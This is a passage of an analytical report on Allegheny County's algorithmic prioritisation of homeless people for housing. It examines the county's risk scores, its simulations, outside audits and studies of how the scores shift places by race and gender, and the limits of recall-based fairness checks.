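But staff in Allegheny County can also discuss a case when the score doesn't fit what a person has told them. The people they put forward may be in more danger than their records suggest, and if so, the unhoused people used to estimate their risk are in less danger than they are. Other people with high scores aren't housed because nobody can find them. If one of them has left the county, their record shows no shelter stay, and with an e of 0.8 that misleading zero counts five times. Both errors would make the model underestimate risk among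 the kind of people the county houses.

The weighting also works only because housing is scarce and some high scorers don't get it. If the county had enough apartments for everyone with a score of 10, e would be 1 for all of them, and there would be no unhoused people with that score to weight.

### Predicting who will stay in a shelter for a long time

A study by three county analysts and Alexei Alexandrov, summarised in a policy brief from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, comes closer to choosing people by what housing would change for them. Half of shelter stays end within about two weeks, and fewer than 10% of people are in a shelter a year after they entered. A fifth of shelter users account for 64% of the nights. Arranging an apartment can take months, so giving one to a typical new arrival would often mean housing someone who was about to leave the shelter anyway.

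The researchers built a model that uses health, court, employment and housing records to predict, on the day someone enters a shelter, whether their homelessness will be prolonged. Its AUC is 0.70, about the same as the AHA's homelessness model.

| People flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 41.1% | 3.3% |
| Top 5% | 36.6% | 14.7% |
| Top 10% | 31.3% | 25.1% |
| Everyone | 12.5% | 100% |

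The federal label of chronic homelessness did hardly better than no screening. The brief also objects that the label is based on past homelessness, so help comes after most of the damage, and that someone who stays on a friend's sofa for a few months may lose their place in the queue.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives as its main result that housing the people the model selects would do 2.4 times as much good per apartment, but the county describes this figure in two ways. In the brief, it is the ratio of extended shelter stays prevented, compared with "the current approach". On the county's web page, it applies to shelter days, compared with giving the apartment to the average shelter resident.

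If "the current approach" in the brief means the AHA, the brief implies that the county's own score is less than half as effective as the new model. The web page claims only that the model beats choosing shelter residents at random. The precision figures fit this weaker claim, since 31.3% in the top tenth is 2.5 times the overall rate of 12.5%. Neither description names the AHA as the comparison, so the 2.5-fold figure is not evidence that the new model would improve on the AHA.

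It is also a projection that depends on housing working at least as well for the people the model selects as for everyone else. Ortuzar and colleagues come closest to testing this. They divided participants into quarters by predicted risk of homelessness and found that the subsidy's effect grew from each quarter to the next. It was about twice as large in the highest-risk quarter as in the lowest. The groups were too small to rule out equal effects, but the pattern is what the county would hope for.

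Poor health may reduce the benefit of short-term rent help. In Los Angeles, Blackwell and Gross found that getting an apartment through rapid rehousing lowered later homelessness by 13.9 points among people without a serious mental illness, a substance use disorder or a life-threatening diagnosis. Among people with any of these, the reduction was 8.1 points, although more of them would otherwise have been homeless. A jail or probation record did not reduce the benefit, which was 13.9 points for people with a record and 10.4 for people without. These differences are suggestive at best, but if they are real, ranking people partly by their risk of hospital care may direct short-term rent help to people who need longer-lasting help.

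### Greatest benefit or greatest need?

An agency could rank people by estimated benefit. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) designed such a system for Los Angeles in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*. It estimates each person's chance of leaving homelessness with each kind of help, then deducts points based on how scarce that help is. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance with basic services, which have no deduction, and a 70% chance with supportive housing, which has a deduction of 30 points. She scores 50 for services and 40 for housing, so the system doesn't place her in a queue for an apartment. On the county's past data, the method raised the rate of exits from homelessness by 5.16%, or about 500 more people a year.

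That woman could be sicker than everyone who gets an apartment, and anyone who thinks the worst off have the strongest claim will object. They have a good case, because a home is valuable even if it prevents none of the events in the county's databases. The people Santa Clara's programme housed stayed housed for 93% of the time that Raven and colleagues followed them, while their jail and hospital records barely changed. Counting only prevented events would make that programme look like a near failure. Raven and colleagues similarly point out that housing may have come too late to save the participants who died, but that most of those in the programme had been housed before they died.

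Ranking people by how much they would benefit can also disadvantage those whom the available services serve badly. If rapid rehousing does little for people with schizophrenia because it comes with too little care, a system that maximises benefit will stop offering it to them, even though adding the care might be better.

But choosing Amir over Carl means accepting a 10-point reduction in risk instead of a 30-point one, so for the choice to be justified, each point for Amir has to count at least three times as much as a point for Carl. Some people would accept that weighting, but an agency that ranks by risk makes that choice without anyone having agreed to it. Concern for the worst off also doesn't really support ranking people by risk of jail, because Amir's 80% is only his predicted risk of jail, and Carl may be colder, sicker and more frightened tonight.

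For long-term homelessness, prioritising the people who are worst off and prioritising those whom housing would help most mostly favour the same people. Someone who would otherwise spend a year in a shelter is badly off and also has a lot to gain from an apartment. This is a better reason to give homelessness a large weight than the accuracy of any model. The two approaches differ over health outcomes, where housing may change risk least for the people at greatest risk.

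To find out whether housing prevents the outcomes the score predicts, a county has to measure how housing affects different people. The clearest way to do this is a lottery, but a pure lottery ignores need. Bryan Wilder and Pim Welle, who both worked on the 2026 update, address this conflict in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2025). *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes a design for programmes that use a risk score to assign people to different first-come, first-served queues. The design adds some chance to the choice of queue while still favouring people at high risk.

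The paper tests this on records of 2,317 people from a housing programme in a large American county. It simulates the outcomes and assumes everyone gets the same benefit from housing, so the test can show how quickly a county might learn the average effect, but not whether someone like Amir gains less than someone like Carl.

Tang and colleagues consider it unethical to deny people housing for an experiment. That is a strong objection when an apartment would otherwise stand empty, but Santa Clara County and Denver had far more eligible people than places, so some people would have missed out with or without an experiment. Allegheny County also has far more eligible people than places. Its scores run only from 1 to 10, so many households tie, and a lottery among those still tied after the county applies its other rules would not take housing from anyone with a higher score.

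## Who gains and who loses when the outcomes change?

Allegheny County has twice changed what its ranking measures. In 2020 it replaced the VI-SPDAT questionnaire with a score predicting three harms, and in 2025 it gave future homelessness half the weight. Neither change added housing, so everyone who moved up the list displaced someone else.

### The 2020 forecast

Before the first change, the Centre for Social Data Analytics simulated filling a year of vacancies with each tool, using the same rules both times. It used 2,244 assessments of single adults and 687 of families, most from 2019, to fill the 415 single places and 192 family places the county expected to become available.

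More than half of the places went to different people: 239 of the single places and 106 of the family places.

| Group | Single places, VI-SPDAT | Single places, 2020 score | Family places, VI-SPDAT | Family places, 2020 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 127 | 203 | 99 | 85 |
| Chronically homeless | 298 | 242 | 44 | 34 |
| Women | 137 | 123 | 165 | 163 |
| Aged 24 or under | 77 | 63 | 22 | 20 |
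| Everyone | 415 | 415 | 192 | 192 |

Black single people gained 76 places, which raised their share from 31% to 49%. The researchers suspected uneven disclosure on the VI-SPDAT. Many people with a jail record had told interviewers that they had never been in jail, and early evidence suggested that these false answers were not random. The researchers could not explain why Black families lost 14 places.

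Chronically homeless single people lost 56 places in the simulation, even though the rules gave them priority. Among single people, those who would lose a place had an average AHA score of 4.57, compared with 9.19 for those who would gain one. The researchers took this as a sign that the people losing places were at low risk of the three harms. That reasoning is partly circular, because the simulation used the same score to choose who gained places. Of the 239 people who would lose a place, 149 were chronically homeless, and the score was not designed to measure their risk of staying that way.

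### What happened after the launch

Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, tested whether the change reduced racial gaps in practice. They used 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults between January 2018 and March 2022, about two thirds from before the launch. They checked whether each assessment led to enrolment with a housing provider. Enrolment entitles a person to casework and help finding a home, but does not mean they have moved in. They also calculated the AHA scores that people assessed before the launch would have received.

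The score clearly influenced decisions. Before the launch, a higher AHA score had no clear effect on a person's odds of enrolling, once the researchers adjusted for eligibility and other characteristics. After the launch, each extra point raised those odds by about 35%.

Black clients also did better on the new score. Their average VI-SPDAT score had been 7.5, compared with 8.4 for white clients. After the launch, their average AHA score was 7.1, compared with 6.6. But the gap in enrolment remained:

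| | Black clients enrolled | White clients enrolled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 14.5% | 17.6% | 3.1 points |
| After the launch | 19.5% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |

The small increase in the gap means little, because a rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests the true change could be anything from a narrowing of about 3 points to a widening of about 5.

These figures imply that Black clients' share of enrolments rose only from about 46% to 47%, far less than the simulated rise from 31% to 49%. The shares are not fully comparable, because the simulation also included young adults and people of other or unknown race. If people of other or unknown race got about 12% of the simulated places, matching their share of the original research data, then Black people's share of the places given to Black or white people rose from about 35% to 56% in the simulation.

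Much of the forecast gain came from a baseline that was too low. The simulation combined the VI-SPDAT with rules the county had written for the new score, so it did not reproduce how the county had been filling places. It was a reasonable way to compare the two scores under one set of rules, but a poor way to estimate how much would change at launch.

Cheng and colleagues left out families and did not report enrolment rates for chronically homeless people, so the study did not test the two largest losses in the forecast.

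### Why the gap did not close

The best-supported explanation is the interview that staff use when the county has too little data on someone. Staff must offer it to people who are new to the county or its records, who have not lived there consistently, or who are fleeing domestic violence. White clients had less data in local records on average, and 24.5% of them had the interview, compared with 11.8% of Black clients.

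The county then uses the higher of the interview score and the AHA score, so an interview can raise a person's position but never lower it. In the study, the two scores were unrelated among people who had both, which makes taking the higher one a considerable advantage. If every score from 1 to 10 is equally likely, one score averages 5.5, but the higher of two unrelated scores averages about 7.2.

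Among people ranked by their interview score, 30.0% of white clients enrolled, compared with 15.4% of Black clients. The published figures imply that among everyone else after the launch, 21% to 22% of white clients and about 20% of Black clients enrolled. More than half of the overall gap therefore came from the interview route, which covered only about one client in seven.

Eligibility rules seem to explain little of the gap. White clients were slightly more likely to be chronically homeless (38.6% compared with 35.4%) and to report a disability, both of which make clients eligible for more housing. But among interviewed clients with the same score and quality of data, Black clients' odds of enrolling were about 50% lower than white clients'. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for eligibility, age, gender and the date of the assessment, the odds were still about 48% lower, though with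 only 371 assessments the adjusted difference could be due to chance.

There is less evidence about staff discretion. Strict rules limit how far staff can move someone on the list, but staff sometimes offer interviews outside the required cases. They also have to find people when a place comes up. If staff can't reach someone for 45 days, that person comes off the list unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. A group that is harder to reach could therefore lose places even when its scores are fair. The study did not measure this separately.

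The pandemic makes all of these comparisons less certain. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order took effect five months before the launch, and the county changed its programmes in response. The researchers had no similar county for comparison, so they could not separate the effect of the score from everything else that changed in 2020.

One of the four researchers had led the development of the AHA, another had advised on its methods, and a third had been a part-time intern for the county. The county could comment on the paper but not block it. These ties are less worrying because the paper did not report a success.

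### The women the 2020 score missed

The consultancy Eticas completed its outside audit before the launch. For each harm, Castillo and colleagues counted how many of the single adults who later experienced it had scored below 9, and so had looked low-risk.

| Single adults | Psychiatric stays missed | Frequent emergency visits missed | Jail bookings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 54% | 57% | 62% |
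| Men | 41% | 41% | 61% |
| Black | 43% | 46% | 62% |
| White | 49% | 51% | 59% |
| Veterans | 60% | 58% | 79% |
| Other than veterans | 46% | 49% | 60% |

The auditors rated the risk to women as medium and the risk to Black people as low. They described the difference between women and men as less than 10 percentage points, but their own tables show a difference of 13 points for psychiatric stays and 16 for emergency visits. The data included 447 women with frequent emergency visits, and the score would have identified about 70 more of them if it had missed women at the same rate as men.

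The likely cause is how the score combines outcomes. Single women were more likely than single men to have frequent emergency visits (28% compared with 21%) but much less likely to be booked into jail (14% compared with 25%). A woman whose only high risk is emergency visits gets a middling total, while a man at risk of both outcomes gets points for each.

The low rating for race fits single people better than families. Among adults in families who were later booked into jail, the score missed 68% of Black adults and 51% of white adults. These groups had only 72 and 35 people, so the difference could be due to chance. But Black adults in families were also less likely than white adults in families to score 8 or more (9.6% compared with 12.9%), although the two groups had almost the same rates of jail bookings and frequent emergency visits. Both findings fit the simulation, in which Black families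 lost places.

People without a disability fared worst. The score missed 90% of the single adults without a disability who were later booked into jail, compared with 58% of those with one. The auditors did not object, because the difference favoured the more vulnerable group. They had also worried that the score might favour chronically homeless people too much, but rated that risk as low. Chronically homeless people lost the most places in the simulation.

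The auditors advised the county to keep checking whether the score and the wider system were failing women. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) acknowledged the finding and the advice in its response, and described the difference as slight.

### From the 2020 score to the 2026 score

The next major update shifted housing places further towards men. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services compared the people who rank high enough under each score to have a good chance of housing, meaning single people who score 10 and families who score 7 or more.

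| | Singles, 2020 score | Singles, 2026 score | Families, 2020 score | Families, 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 23% | 83% | 71% |
| Men | 68% | 77% | 17% | 29% |
| Black | 52% | 53% | 58% | 56% |
| White | 45% | 46% | 40% | 43% |

The county acknowledged that more men and fewer women would get housing, but concluded that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources".

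That is true of race but not of gender. Women's share of the top-scoring singles fell by almost a quarter, and men's share of the high-scoring families rose by about 70%. If the 415 single and 192 family places in the 2020 simulation were divided in these proportions, the update would move about 52 places from women to men. In the simulation, women lost only 16 places in the switch from the VI-SPDAT to the 2020 score.

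On its web page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives a second set of figures for people scoring 10, which show an even larger fall, from 34% to 24%.

Women were already under-represented among the top-scoring single adults. They made up about 36% of the single adults assessed after the 2020 launch in the data that Cheng and colleagues used. In families, women's share of the top scorers under the 2020 score had been close to their share of all adults, which was 82% in the families that Castillo and colleagues studied.

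The county attributes the shift to men's higher risk of homelessness within a year (38%, compared with 26% for women). This is plausible because, if the same rates applied to single adults, women would be about 28% of those who became homeless, closer to their new share of top scores than to their share of applicants. A ranking that selects only the people at highest risk can also easily widen a difference in average risk.

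The audit data show more generally how the choice of outcome affects the balance between men and women. Women were 41% of the single adults in those data, but their share of the people who had each harm varied widely:

| Outcome | Women's share of the single adults who had it |
|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | 49% |
| Psychiatric stay | 39% |
| Jail booking | 29% |

The update halved the weight on emergency visits, the outcome that favours women most, and gave half the total weight to an outcome that favours men. Rates of the three original harms differed by only about three percentage points or less between Black and white single adults, much less than between women and men. This helps explain why reweighting those harms would have little effect on the racial shares.

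The shift towards men may be justified. Housing prevents homelessness more reliably than it prevents the other outcomes, so if men really are more likely to stay homeless, it makes sense to house more of them. But part of the gap between men and women may come from homeless women missing from the records. The county would need to rule that out before it could be confident that the men who gain places are at greater risk than the women who lose them.

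The comparison also covers less than the one in 2020. The county did not simulate who would get the available places under its rules, or report the effect on young adults, domestic violence victims or chronically homeless people. The last omission is surprising because chronically homeless people lost the most places in the 2020 simulation and might be expected to gain from the new outcome. The county also did not report results for Black women separately or repeat the audit's test of how often the score misses women. It wrote that the audit had found "few concerns" but did not mention the medium rating for women.

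### What equal recall can hide

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services tested for missed cases in its newest score, which helps find people for the Street Stabilization Team, a psychiatric outreach pilot. For each of two groups, it calculated the score's recall, which is the share of people with at least one of the four predicted events whom the score finds. It then divided one group's recall by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means the score finds the same share in both groups. The county considers ratios from 0.7 to 1.3 good, but gives no reason for those limits.

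The combined score passes, with a ratio of 0.86 for non-white people compared with white people and 0.97 for women compared with men. A simple rule of thumb the county used for comparison had ratios of 0.93 and 0.89, so the combined score was less even by race but more even by gender.

The four component models are less even than the combined score. The county published their recall for each group but left the interpretation to readers. These are the ratios it implies:

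| Model | Non-white compared with white | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| Jail booking | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Shelter or outreach contact | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Fatal overdose | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Two of the eight ratios fall outside the county's limits. The hospitalisation model identifies 18.0% of the non-white people who are later hospitalised against their will, but only 11.5% of the white people who are. In the shelter model, the rate is higher for white people. Someone who checks only the combined score would not see either difference.

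A ratio of recalls has a more serious limitation when the outcome is biased, because it counts only people whose harm was recorded. Suppose 100 women and 100 men on the street each have a psychiatric crisis, and the county records 50 of the women's crises and 80 of the men's. A score that finds a tenth of the recorded cases in each group finds 5 women and 8 men, so the ratio is a perfect 1. If the score finds none of the people whose crises went unrecorded, it has reached 5% of all the women in crisis and 8% of the men. The true ratio is therefore 0.63, which the county would consider a failure.

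The error can also be in the opposite direction. The county counts an involuntary hospitalisation only if someone files a petition and it is upheld. If people are quicker to file petitions against non-white residents than against white residents with the same symptoms, a model could achieve high recall for non-white residents by predicting how others will react to them, and the ratio would look like a sign that the model serves them well.

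Fatal overdose is the outcome least exposed to this problem. It is also the outcome on which women do worst. The model identified 7.4% of the women who died of an overdose and 11.5% of the men. Those percentages represent only about 9 women and 21 men, so the difference could easily be due to chance.
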